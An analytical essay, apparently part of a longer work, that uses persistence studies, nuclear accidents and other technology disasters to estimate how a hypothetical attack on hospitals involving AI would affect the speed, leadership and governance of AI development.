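The hospital attack would destroy almost none of what AI development needs. The chips, the engineers' skills and the published research would all survive, as would most of the demand. Standard growth theory predicts that an economy that has lost only equipment will recover fast, because replacing the equipment earns high returns, and AI developers would have little to replace. This favours the first view, at least for the speed of progress.

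But the initial slowdown would come from decisions by governments, investors and customers, and it would last as long as they kept to those decisions. In that respect, a financial crisis is a closer comparison than a bombing. If frightened investors stopped paying for research and new data centres, some of the loss could be permanent even though every existing chip still worked.

Destroyed cities are also an imperfect comparison for a technology that loses public trust. A harbour is as useful after an air raid as before it, but an AI system is less useful to a hospital if patients refuse it. Hiroshima recovered despite the fear of radiation, so distrust does not always prevent recovery. Nuclear power may be a better comparison, because it had to overcome distrust of the technology itself.

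The evidence from cities is an even poorer guide to whether a disaster would change which company leads in AI. Osaka's harbour could not move to Nagoya after the war, but a disgraced AI company's engineers and customers can move to a competitor within months, and nothing in particular would then draw them back. The portage towns suggest that a leader can keep its position because people are used to it and others are already there, but the same forces would protect a new leader once people had gathered around it. A given disaster may therefore be unlikely to change the leader, but such a change may be hard to reverse if it happens.

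Of these cases, the Black Death gives the least support to the idea that governance returns to its earlier path after a shock. It also offers little help in predicting the new path. The hospital attack could strengthen regulators in one country and the security services in another, depending on who was in a position to use it.

Full recovery took from a year in the flooded cities to about 20 years in Japan. Those figures do not translate directly to AI, because companies can restart an idle data centre much faster than anyone can rebuild a city. But if an effect on AI faded as slowly as the damage to Japan's cities, with a half-life of a little over six years, about 72% of it would remain three years after the disaster. Someone who expected the course of AI development to be locked in by then could therefore accept all the evidence for recovery and still think the disaster mattered.

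## Effects that last for centuries, and doubts about the studies that find them

Japan's bombed cities recovered within about 20 years, but some economists and political scientists believe that other shocks changed people's attitudes for centuries. If a disaster changed attitudes to AI for that long, its effect on governance would have barely faded by lock-in, even if lock-in were 30 years away.

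The evidence comes from persistence studies, which trace differences between places today to events at least a decade ago, and often much longer. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* describes a survey of such studies in leading journals from 2000 to 2021. Half of them concerned effects over decades, and 47% concerned effects over centuries. In simplified form, most of them estimate b in

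outcome today = b × exposure to the past event + other influences

If b is 0, the event had no lasting effect. Other influences make b hard to estimate, because the places that suffered most may have been different to begin with, or something else may have happened to them since.

### The slave trade and trust

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, asked whether Africans whose ancestors lost many people to slavery trust others less today. The slave trade gave people a reason to betray each other, because they could protect themselves by trading a captured neighbour for guns. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone recorded how 144 former slaves had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken about 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that distrust became a useful rule of thumb, which parents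 taught to their children.

They used a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries, who rated their trust in relatives, neighbours and others on a four-point scale. They estimated how many people traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups, relative to the size of its land, using shipping records and lists of slaves' ethnic origins. Trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure to the slave trade. This effect is modest, and by their figures the slave trade accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

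Groups that were already less trusting may have sold more slaves. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many slaves traders took but should not otherwise have affected trust. Groups from further inland are more trusting today. In Europe and Asia, where there was no comparable slave trade, they found no significant link between trust and distance from the sea.

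They also looked at people who had moved, because movers keep their beliefs but no longer live under the same local courts and officials. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now lived, so most of the effect seems to come from inherited beliefs rather than bad institutions.

The trade lasted more than 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey. Nunn and Wantchekon accept that the trade's effect on trust may still be fading. The hospital attack would last three weeks, so their result, even if correct, is a poor guide to how long people would remember the attack.

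### Antisemitism over six centuries

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, Christians in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares 325 towns where Jews had lived in the Middle Ages. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns that had had a plague-era pogrom as in the others. The Nazi Party's share of the 1928 vote was 1.5 times as high in the pogrom towns, though the party won only 2.6% nationally that year. The pogrom towns also sent more letters to an antisemitic newspaper, saw more attacks on synagogues in 1938 and deported a higher proportion of their Jews.

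The figure for attacks is based on few cases. Voigtländer and Voth counted 20 pogroms in the 1920s, 19 of them in places with a record of medieval violence against Jews. If one of the 19 had happened elsewhere, the ratio would have fallen by about half. The other four measures show the same pattern, which gives the finding some support.

Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved in or married there, so children grew up among people who shared the same prejudices. Church carvings, passion plays and festivals may have sustained the hatred even where no Jews remained. Every year until 1968, the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews.

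However, this hatred was older than the plague. Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms as a sign of which towns were already the most antisemitic, and think defeat in the First World War later made violence more likely again. Their study is therefore evidence that an attitude can last for centuries, but not that a sudden disaster can create one.

### Why 100 towns may be worth only 12

Neighbouring places tend to be alike, which can make chance patterns look like the work of history. Suppose that 100 towns lie in ten valleys, with ten towns in each, and that an army sacked every town in five of the valleys in 1600. A researcher finds that people in the sacked towns are less trusting today. But the towns in a valley share employers, schools and newspapers, so they would have similar levels of trust anyway. If n is the number of towns, m the number in each valley, and ρ the correlation between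 two towns in the same valley, the towns contain as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent towns. With ρ = 0.8 that is 100 / 8.2, or about 12.

The error matters because researchers judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A t-statistic above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant. The table shows what happens to a t-statistic of 4 that a researcher calculated as if all 100 towns were independent.

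| Correlation within a valley | Equivalent number of independent towns | Correct t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 1.4 |

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly warned that many well-known results might arise only because neighbouring places resemble each other. In a 2024 paper with the same title, he and Timothy Conley scattered 250 imaginary towns at random and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar ones. The t-statistic for a link between the values should have exceeded 2 in about 5% of the simulations. Without a correction for the similarity between neighbours, it did so in 38%, and it exceeded 4 in 8%. Because of that similarity, the 250 towns provided only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

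Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 published persistence studies. They corrected for broad geographical trends, such as the contrast between northern and southern Italy, and for the similarity of nearby places. In most of the original studies, the reported probability of getting so strong a result by chance was about 1 in 1,000 or lower. After the corrections, only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5% level. The probability of a chance result this strong was then 7% for the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote. It was 58% for the link between the slave trade and trust in neighbours, though Conley and Kelly had also added controls for three Nigerian cities.

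Conley and Kelly emphasise that the other 28 effects may still be real. Their method usually divides the map into only four large regions, and with so few, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant. Many real but modest effects would fail that test. After the corrections, the data behind most of these studies are compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

### Voth's reply

In *Persistence* (2020), Hans-Joachim Voth had already answered Kelly's first paper. He co-wrote one of the disputed studies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but some of his objections are strong. Kelly had tested the simplest version of each result, without the controls for geography that the original authors usually went on to add. One study had found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were better educated. In Kelly's test, random patterns did better than the real data 56% of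 the time, but this fell to 1% when Voth put back the original controls. Voth also complained that, of the five measures of antisemitism, Kelly had used only the Nazi vote, which gave the weakest result. For attacks on synagogues, random patterns did better only 2% of the time.

In their 2024 paper, Conley and Kelly respond to some of Voth's objections. They used versions with the full set of controls, and the Prussian result was still not significant, with a 12% probability of arising by chance. Voth had also argued that a standard correction, which Conley devised in 1999, was sufficient. Nunn and Wantchekon had used it, and their results hardly changed. Conley and Kelly's simulations suggest that this correction is too weak when places resemble each other over long distances. But they again tested only the Nazi vote, so they haven't answered Voth's complaint about the other four measures.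 The case for persistent antisemitism seems stronger than the case for persistent distrust, but both are less secure than they looked in 2012.

In *Persistence* (2021), Jaime Sevilla reanalysed seven persistence papers, including both of these, and reached a somewhat more favourable verdict, finding "moderate evidence" of long-term effects that pass from parents to children. On average, one standard deviation more exposure to a past event was associated with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the studies that used natural experiments to isolate cause and effect, the figure was only 0.11, which would account for little more than 1% of the variation. Sevilla calls these averages naive. Five of his seven papers are also among Conley and Kelly's 30, and none of the five was significant at the 5% level after Conley and Kelly's main correction.

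### The cases nobody publishes

Sevilla checked the seven papers because William MacAskill was considering citing them in a book about the long-term future, so they are not a fair sample of historical shocks. Published studies in general are not a fair sample either. Voth points out that journals contain very few papers showing that an event left no trace. For example, places that once burned women as witches might be expected to treat women worse today, for much the same reasons that antisemitism might persist, but he knows of no paper that shows this. He suspects that researchers may have looked and found nothing.

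Researchers can also choose from many possible links to test. With 20 historical events and 20 modern outcomes, there are 400 possible pairs, and about 20 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if history had no effect. Voth suggests that researchers announce in advance which links they will test.

Once researchers have found a pattern, they can easily invent a plausible explanation for it. One study found that self-employment in Kaliningrad varied across industries in 2010 in a similar way to 1925, although the Soviet Union had replaced nearly all of the German population after 1945. The proposed explanation was that the new residents had noticed which businesses suited the region and passed the knowledge on through half a century of communism. Voth thinks it far more likely that the pattern lasted because the factories and the geography had stayed the same.

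Inheritance within families is a more believable route, but its effect fades over long periods. According to research Voth cites, parents' attitudes explain 7% to 11% of the variation in their grown-up children's trust and willingness to take risks. Very roughly, a child would inherit a third of the parents' difference from the average, so about 1% of it would remain after four generations. Transmission may be stronger than this rough calculation implies, but antisemitism probably lasted six centuries partly because towns, churches and festivals hardly changed.

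Where such conditions were missing, the effect often weakened or disappeared. Voigtländer and Voth found much less persistence in cities that grew rapidly after 1750 and in trading cities, where prejudice was bad for business. When Conley and Kelly split the data from 27 studies by region, the effect reversed in at least one region in 18 of the studies. Another study that Voth discusses found that people care less about tradition if their ancestors lived in an unstable climate, where the habits of earlier generations were less useful. If that is right, attitudes to AI should be less durable than most, because an opinion formed about the systems of 2026 may soon be out of date.

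The proportion of shocks that have lasting effects would be the most useful number here, but none of this evidence provides it. Suppose 30 studies have each found a genuine effect. Lasting effects would be normal if researchers had examined 40 events to find them, but very rare if they had examined 4,000. The studies show at most that a disaster could change attitudes to AI for a very long time, and they give no reason to expect that the hospital attack would.

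### Effects that disappear and return

An effect may also be invisible for decades and then reappear. During the Second World War, German soldiers massacred the inhabitants of a number of Greek villages. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* describes research on the Greek debt crisis some 65 years later, when many Greeks blamed Germany for harsh spending cuts. Sales of German cars fell more in areas that had suffered massacres than elsewhere, though there had been no sign of a difference before the crisis.

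Politicians can revive a memory deliberately. The many Austrian towns that Ottoman armies pillaged in 1529 and 1683 did not vote further to the right than others until 2005, when the Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the EU. In Ukraine, the communities that suffered most from Stalin's famine were the most opposed to Moscow early in the Second World War and again around the collapse of the Soviet Union. But they were less anti-Russian than other communities between 1946 and 1958, when Moscow could credibly threaten to punish them again.

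These cases do not fit the fading-gap formula, in which an effect shrinks by the same fraction every year. They also make persistence harder to measure, because a researcher could miss a real effect by checking the wrong year, or find a false one by having many years to choose from. After the hospital attack, opinion polls might return to normal within two years, but a politician in 2045 who wanted to restrict AI could still win votes by reminding people of the attack. That campaign would then be partly responsible for any new law.

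### The generation that lives through it

The evidence is better for effects that last a lifetime. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2025), in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, reviewed research on recessions, inflation, wars, terrorist attacks, pandemics and natural disasters. They conclude that these shocks affect people's politics, attitudes to risk and trust in institutions, and that the effects are stronger and last longer in people who experience the shocks as young adults. Researchers can study people who lived through the event, so they do not have to explain how an attitude outlasted everyone who first held it.

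According to Giuliano and Spilimbergo, economic shocks generally move people to the political right, while the effects of other shocks vary with the circumstances. The hospital attack is more like a terrorist attack than a recession, so its political effect would be hard to predict.

Even lifelong effects can be hard to separate from earlier differences. In the years after German reunification, people from the former East Germany favoured government intervention more than people from the West did, and one estimate was that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. But Voth notes later work showing that before 1945 the East already had more Communist voters, more women in work and fewer people in church than the West. The 45 years of communist rule may therefore have partly preserved existing differences rather than created them.

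A lasting change in one generation would also have a limited effect on national opinion. People aged 18 to 25 make up about 13% of adults between 18 and 80, if every age group is the same size. If the hospital attack permanently reduced their support for medical AI by 20 percentage points, while everyone else soon returned to their earlier views, support among all adults would end up about 2.5 points lower.

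The effect on governance could be larger once these people held senior jobs. Thirty years after the attack they would be 48 to 55, and many would be running hospitals, ministries and companies. But if lock-in came after three years, they would be 21 to 28 and have little power. The attack might change technical direction sooner, since people choose their careers at about this age. A computer science student who saw the attack might go into security instead of building autonomous agents, and could be working there within a year or two.

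## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power is the most researched case of accidents affecting a technology's growth. Accidents explain only part of its decline, although many people believe they ended its growth. Chernobyl seems to have reduced construction in much of the world, and Fukushima led Japan to shut down all its reactors. But the decline began before Three Mile Island, and it has since ended in some countries but not in others.

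In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Studies have found no deaths or illnesses from the radiation, but *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) puts the clean-up cost at about $1 billion. These effects place the accident at the very bottom of the mid-sized range. The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. It spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and the response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

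### A decline that began before 1979

Construction began on 44 reactors worldwide in 1976, the most in any year, according to NucNet's *Report points to steady decrease in nuclear reactors under construction*. The number began to fall sharply in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island.

American utilities had lost their enthusiasm for nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report that the utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all American cancellations came before 1979, so the accident cannot have caused them.

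The main reason was probably that demand was growing more slowly. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and by about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Demand doubles in ten years at 7% growth and in 23 years at 3%. Utilities that had ordered reactors for the faster growth soon had far too many power stations. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at the year's peak, and by 1975 they had 35% more.

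Reactors were also getting more expensive. Builders sometimes began work with only 10% of the design finished. Federal and state regulators reviewed projects separately, and some projects cost ten times their original budget. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for plants that earned nothing during years of construction. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors had to bear overruns that utilities had passed on to customers. Economists disagree about how much each of these factors mattered. Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation on construction.

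Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the accident much more of the blame. They point out that between 1980 and 1984 utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with only three before the accident. They also combined data from other nuclear countries to estimate how the United States would have developed without Three Mile Island, and concluded that it could have had 200 more reactors today. But their estimate of the accident's effect also includes the effects of anything else that set the United States apart from those countries after 1979, such as its surplus of power stations and its newly competitive market.

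The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Koomey and Hultman accept that stricter rules after the accident raised costs and caused delays at plants under construction. They mainly doubt that utilities would have ordered new plants without the accident. The accident was probably one reason utilities abandoned many half-built reactors, but it had much less effect on new orders, which had almost stopped already.

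### Two estimates of the damage

To separate the accidents from these other causes, Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Her measure was the capacity of the reactors on which each country started construction in a given year. In simplified form, her model is

log(starts this year) = a × log(starts last year) + b × log(energy use last year) + effects of accidents + other influences

Csereklyei's analysis accounts for the tendency of countries already building reactors to keep building them, and for growing economies' need for more power. It finds that Three Mile Island had a large and lasting effect in the United States but no detectable effect worldwide. Chernobyl did have a worldwide effect, and Csereklyei estimates that without it, new construction would have been 82% higher in the years affected. That figure is rough because most countries started no reactors in a typical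 year, and the estimated effect shrinks by about a third once she accounts for a general downward trend.

Csereklyei let the length of an accident's effect vary by country and chose the length that best fitted the data. Chernobyl's effect ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005. In Belgium, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, it had not ended by 2009, the last year of the data. These dates may be unreliable, because the same procedure implies that a 1969 accident at a Swiss reactor, which drew much less media attention than Three Mile Island, held back Chinese construction until 2004. Csereklyei calls such results highly questionable. Her overall conclusion, that an accident's effect can wear off after ten to thirty years but may not, is more reliable than the date for any one country.

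*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, found an immediate and permanent slowdown after 1986 in the growth of the number of operating reactors in 34 countries. The average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on what the model controlled for. The reduction was 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and at most 0.3 in the others.

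The draft also estimates the harm to health from building fewer reactors, since countries without new reactors burned more coal and gas. A fall of 0.301 reactors a year in each of 34 countries over 38 years comes to about 389 missing reactors. Satellite data suggest that the air in nearby cities gets cleaner when a nuclear plant opens, and the draft estimates that this saves about 816,000 years of life per plant. Multiplying that by the 389 missing reactors gives roughly 318 million lost years of life.

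Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take this number literally, partly because their pollution data start in 2001. There are other reasons to think it is too high. It is based on reactors continuing to open at the pre-1986 pace for almost four decades, although construction had peaked ten years before Chernobyl. The calculation also multiplies a benefit per plant by a number of reactors, and many plants have several reactors. France has 57 reactors at 19 plants. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) also calls the health index behind the figure rather high, but still says that Chernobyl almost certainly killed more people through air pollution than through radiation.

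The slowdown also reduced safety, because democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement instead of replacing them, and older reactors have more accidents. Fear of another Chernobyl may therefore have made each remaining reactor somewhat more dangerous, although there were fewer of them.

### Why one study finds fading and the other does not

The two studies disagree about permanence largely because they measure different things. If a country started building four reactors a year until 1976 and then started no more, and each took nine years to build, new reactors would keep opening until 1985 and the total would stop growing in 1986. A count of operating reactors would show a sudden break in the year of Chernobyl, even though the cause was a decision made ten years earlier.

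Worldwide, 33 reactors came into operation in the year before Chernobyl, according to the Austrian climate ministry (BMK), and builders had started most of them in the 1970s. The United States issued no construction permits after 1979, but its number of operating reactors kept rising until the late 1980s. Makarin and colleagues treat this rise as a sign that Three Mile Island did little harm, but reactors already under construction in 1979 explain it better. Some of the fall after 1986 therefore reflects damage from the 1970s, which Csereklyei's data on construction starts would place earlier.

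The draft also uses a single estimate for all the years after 1986. If growth was very low at first and recovered later, the estimate would average the two periods and not show the recovery. Closures matter as well, because a country that opens one reactor and retires another shows no growth. Csereklyei's model can detect the end of an effect, but only as a sudden disappearance in a single year, and it tests so many possible durations that one may be selected by chance. She also left out most plants that utilities abandoned after Three Mile Island, so she probably understates the damage in the United States.

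Construction starts are the better measure of whether developers return to a technology, because they show decisions soon after people make them, so Csereklyei's results deserve more weight on how long the effect lasted. The draft is more useful on why the effect was so much larger in democracies.

### Rivals who used the accident

Nuclear power threatened coal, oil and gas companies, which had lobbied against it since the 1950s. Makarin and colleagues looked for signs that these companies and their allies took advantage of Chernobyl.

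In the United States, fossil fuel companies' political donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations in the 1986 election cycle, and by about 49% over the following decade, though both estimates are statistically weak. Donations returned to normal in the 2000s, then more than doubled after Fukushima. They also seem to have become more effective. Members of Congress who received more of this money were less likely to support nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially in close votes, but not before it. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's vote, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

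Fossil fuel companies didn't buy more newspaper advertising after the accident, but newspapers that already depended on their advertising became more hostile to nuclear power. A newspaper with twice as much of this advertising published over 20% more anti-nuclear articles, by the draft's estimate.

British coal miners lost a year-long strike in 1985, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less. The miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, each of these members gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than other members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and those sponsored by the miners' unions did not talk more about health or clean water, so a general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the increase. The increase began only in 1987, as an election approached.

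This is good evidence that organised rivals used the Chernobyl accident, but not that they stopped many reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power. American orders had ended eight years before the accident, so lobbying after 1986 can't explain why they stopped, though it can help explain why they didn't resume.

Two other findings fit the same explanation. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Environmental groups also opposed nuclear power, and many of them preferred coal at the time. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Local opponents may therefore have worsened the industry's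 existing cost problem.

### Countries that stopped and countries that came back

Governments responded very differently to the same accidents. Most of the recent figures in the table come from *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026).

| Country | Response to an accident | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Referendum after Three Mile Island; plan to close all reactors by 2010 | Among the EU's leading supporters of nuclear power |
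| Italy | Referendum in 1987; closed all four plants | Among the EU members that have outlawed it |
| Belgium | Decided in 2003 to phase out its reactors | Repealed the law in 2025 |
| France | Kept its programme after Chernobyl | 57 reactors; nearly 70% of its electricity |
| Germany | Sped up its phase-out after Fukushima | Closed its last reactors in 2023 |
| Japan | Suspended all 54 reactors after Fukushima | 15 restarted; 10 seeking approval |
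| China | Started 10 reactors in 2010 but only two in 2016 | 64 reactors, with 37 more under construction |

Sweden's response to Three Mile Island shows that a formal decision may be a poor guide to what a country later does. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei reviews, concluded that Sweden would not have held its referendum on nuclear power without the accident. After the referendum, Sweden planned to close all its reactors by the end of 2010, but the government allowed utilities to load fuel into new reactors and build more of them. It didn't bring the closures forward after Chernobyl, which was much more serious and contaminated parts of Sweden. About two-thirds of the reactors were still running at the end of 2010.

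*The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that people in areas of Sweden with more fallout from Chernobyl were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The accident could thus strengthen a party for years without making the government carry out that party's main policy.

Germany's closures have been much harder to reverse, although Fukushima was not their only cause. An earlier government had agreed to a phase-out in 2000, after decades of protests. Angela Merkel's government then extended the reactors' lives, but cancelled the extension three days after the tsunami, so Fukushima largely restored the earlier plan. Friedrich Merz, the current chancellor, regrets the result but calls it irreversible because the operators have already demolished too much of the plants.

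Japan kept most of its reactors intact after the Fukushima accident so it could restart them, but only 15 of the original 54 had restarted 15 years later. Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War had recovered more fully in about the same time, although they had much more to rebuild.

The countries that suffered most from Chernobyl have not been the most hostile to nuclear power. Ukraine gets about half its electricity from nuclear plants. Belarus, where the accident contaminated a third of the land, has since built its first nuclear plant, with Russian help. Csereklyei found no clear link between a country's distance from Chernobyl and how long the accident's effect lasted. A country's need for electricity and its alternatives to nuclear power seem to matter more. France, Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own and kept building reactors after 1986, although France slowed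 down once it had nearly enough.

China's nuclear program shows the risk of judging a slowdown too early. When reactor construction starts there fell to two in 2016, an annual industry report's lead author said this might be "the end of the Chinese exception", according to Dawn's *Number of new nuclear projects at decade low*. China started building nine reactors in 2025.

### Where nuclear power stands now

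Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. But they supplied only about 9% of the world's electricity, down from 17.5% in 1996. The industry's output has recovered, but it is well below what it would have been if it had kept growing with demand.

The recovery is also very uneven. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the capacity under construction at 78 gigawatts, one of the highest levels in 30 years, and half of it is in China. Of the reactors whose construction began in the past decade, 94% were of Chinese or Russian design. In 1985, the United States had 90 of the world's 363 reactors, and Britain and France had another 81. The United States is still the largest producer, but Western companies have lost their lead in building new plants. The accidents probably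 contributed by discouraging orders in democracies, but costs also played a part. Recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, while the estimate for two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

Governments now have new reasons to want nuclear power, including climate change, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and AI's demand for electricity. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, has called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". The Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype* describes how large technology companies are signing long contracts to buy electricity for their data centres from existing and planned reactors, and investing in firms that develop smaller ones.

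Stronger demand for electricity may lead even Three Mile Island to reopen. The accident there, the worst in the history of American nuclear power, destroyed one of the plant's two reactors. The other ran until 2019, when it closed because cheap gas and weak demand for electricity had made it unprofitable, as they had many American reactors. Its owner is now preparing to restart it, according to World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy*.

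The accidents have had a more lasting effect on safety rules than on construction. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators introduced stricter inspections and better training for operators. After Chernobyl, governments promised to tell one another about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Russia still runs eight Chernobyl-type reactors, but it has modified them to correct the flaw that contributed to the explosion. These gains may not be permanent. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes growing political pressure on the American nuclear regulator, including President Trump's dismissal of one of its commissioners without cause.

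### Whether AI is in the same position

The nuclear record suggests that an accident does the most lasting damage to a technology that is already in economic trouble and has organised rivals ready to use the accident against it. The United States met both conditions in 1979, while China met neither and construction there recovered. Germany fits less well, since its reactors were working and its most determined opponents were protesters rather than commercial rivals. A strong political movement may be able to do the same damage that commercial rivals did elsewhere.

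AI is in a much stronger economic position than nuclear power was in 1979. American utilities then had more power stations than they could use, whereas AI companies want so much electricity that they are helping to revive the nuclear industry. The two cases would be much more alike if the hospital attack came after investors had lost confidence in AI and companies had built too many data centres. People might then blame the attack for cancellations that were coming anyway, as they did with Three Mile Island.

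Barnett and colleagues noted that nuclear power also has close substitutes in coal and gas, but AI has no single substitute. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz notes the common objection that AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are one narrow technology. Nuclear power is narrow in much the same way. A country could ban AI from its hospitals after the attack and still use it in banks, factories and the army.

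AI products also change much faster than reactors. A reactor takes years to build and is meant to run for 40 or more, so people who distrust a design may have to live beside it for decades. An AI company can withdraw a model and release a different one within months. This should help AI progress regain its speed sooner after a disaster. But the disaster could also change AI's technical direction more, because a safer design could spread through the industry while people were still alarmed. Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear power. They are expensive, take years to build and need the consent of the people who live nearby, so opponents could delay them in many of the same ways.

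AI also differs from nuclear power in who would gain from a disaster. Coal companies gained whenever a country cancelled a reactor. After the hospital attack, the companies with the most to gain would mainly be other AI developers and firms that sell AI for defence. They would want the hospitals' business and have little reason to campaign against AI itself. Their lobbying could change which company leads, or push developers towards security, without slowing AI down.

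Workers who stand to lose their jobs to AI are a closer match for the coal interests. British miners also stood to lose their jobs, and they used a foreign accident to argue for coal. This gives some support to Sterri and Skjelbred's idea of a union campaign against AI, though the miners won speeches in parliament but no ban, and most of their mines closed anyway. Translators, programmers and clerks would also have to organise across many industries, while the miners already had a powerful union.

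If democracies nevertheless restricted AI after a disaster and other countries did not, leadership could shift to those countries, as it has in reactor building. That would be hard to undo because engineers and suppliers gather where the work is.

Even the shortest effect Csereklyei found, nine years in China, would outlast the time to lock-in if that were three years. But nine years is only long enough to build one or two reactors in succession, while AI companies release several generations of models in that time. If recovery depends on how quickly a company can offer people something new, an effect that took a decade to fade in nuclear power might fade in a year or two in AI.

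## Accidents in other technologies, from airships to driverless cars

Researchers study nuclear accidents closely partly because the industry declined after them. Looking only at such cases would overstate the effect of accidents, since few people write about technologies that kept growing afterward. After accidents in other technologies, passenger airships disappeared, jet airliners spread around the world, and gene therapy stalled for years before recovering. Driverless cars carry far more passengers than they did a few years ago, although two of their best-funded developers have given up.

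### Airships and jet airliners

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Another German airship, already on its way home from Brazil, landed two days later, and nobody ran a passenger airship service across an ocean again.

Airships were already losing to aeroplanes when the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Britain had given up on them after a crash in 1930 killed 48 people, and the US Navy had lost two of its largest by 1935. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939, in about a day instead of the *Hindenburg*'s two or three. Germany finished a sister ship designed for helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and refused to sell Germany any after it annexed Austria. By 1947 airlines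 were flying the Atlantic every day. Without the fire, passenger airships might have lasted until war broke out in 1939, so the accident probably shortened their service by about two years.

Jet travel grew after its early accidents, but Britain, which had pioneered it, fell behind. In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, more than six years before an American one did. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people, and the British authorities grounded the rest. Engineers repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in a fuselage in a water tank until the metal split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the cabin.

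A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958. Boeing's 707 followed three weeks later and could hold about twice as many people. By 1964 jets had taken over most long-distance routes, and outside the Soviet bloc American companies built most of them. The crashes set Britain back four years, but it might have lost its lead even without them. Boeing had decided to build its prototype in 1952, before the two accidents, and its aircraft was bigger, with lower costs per seat.

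### Thalidomide and gene therapy

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe malformations before the manufacturer withdrew it in late 1961. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug.

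In October 1962, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a new drug works before they could sell it. That requirement is still the basis of American drug approval more than 60 years later. The thalidomide disaster was only partly responsible for the law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide. The law's main requirement also had little to do with thalidomide, which the existing safety rules had already kept off the American market.

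Whether the law slowed the introduction of new drugs is disputed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy.

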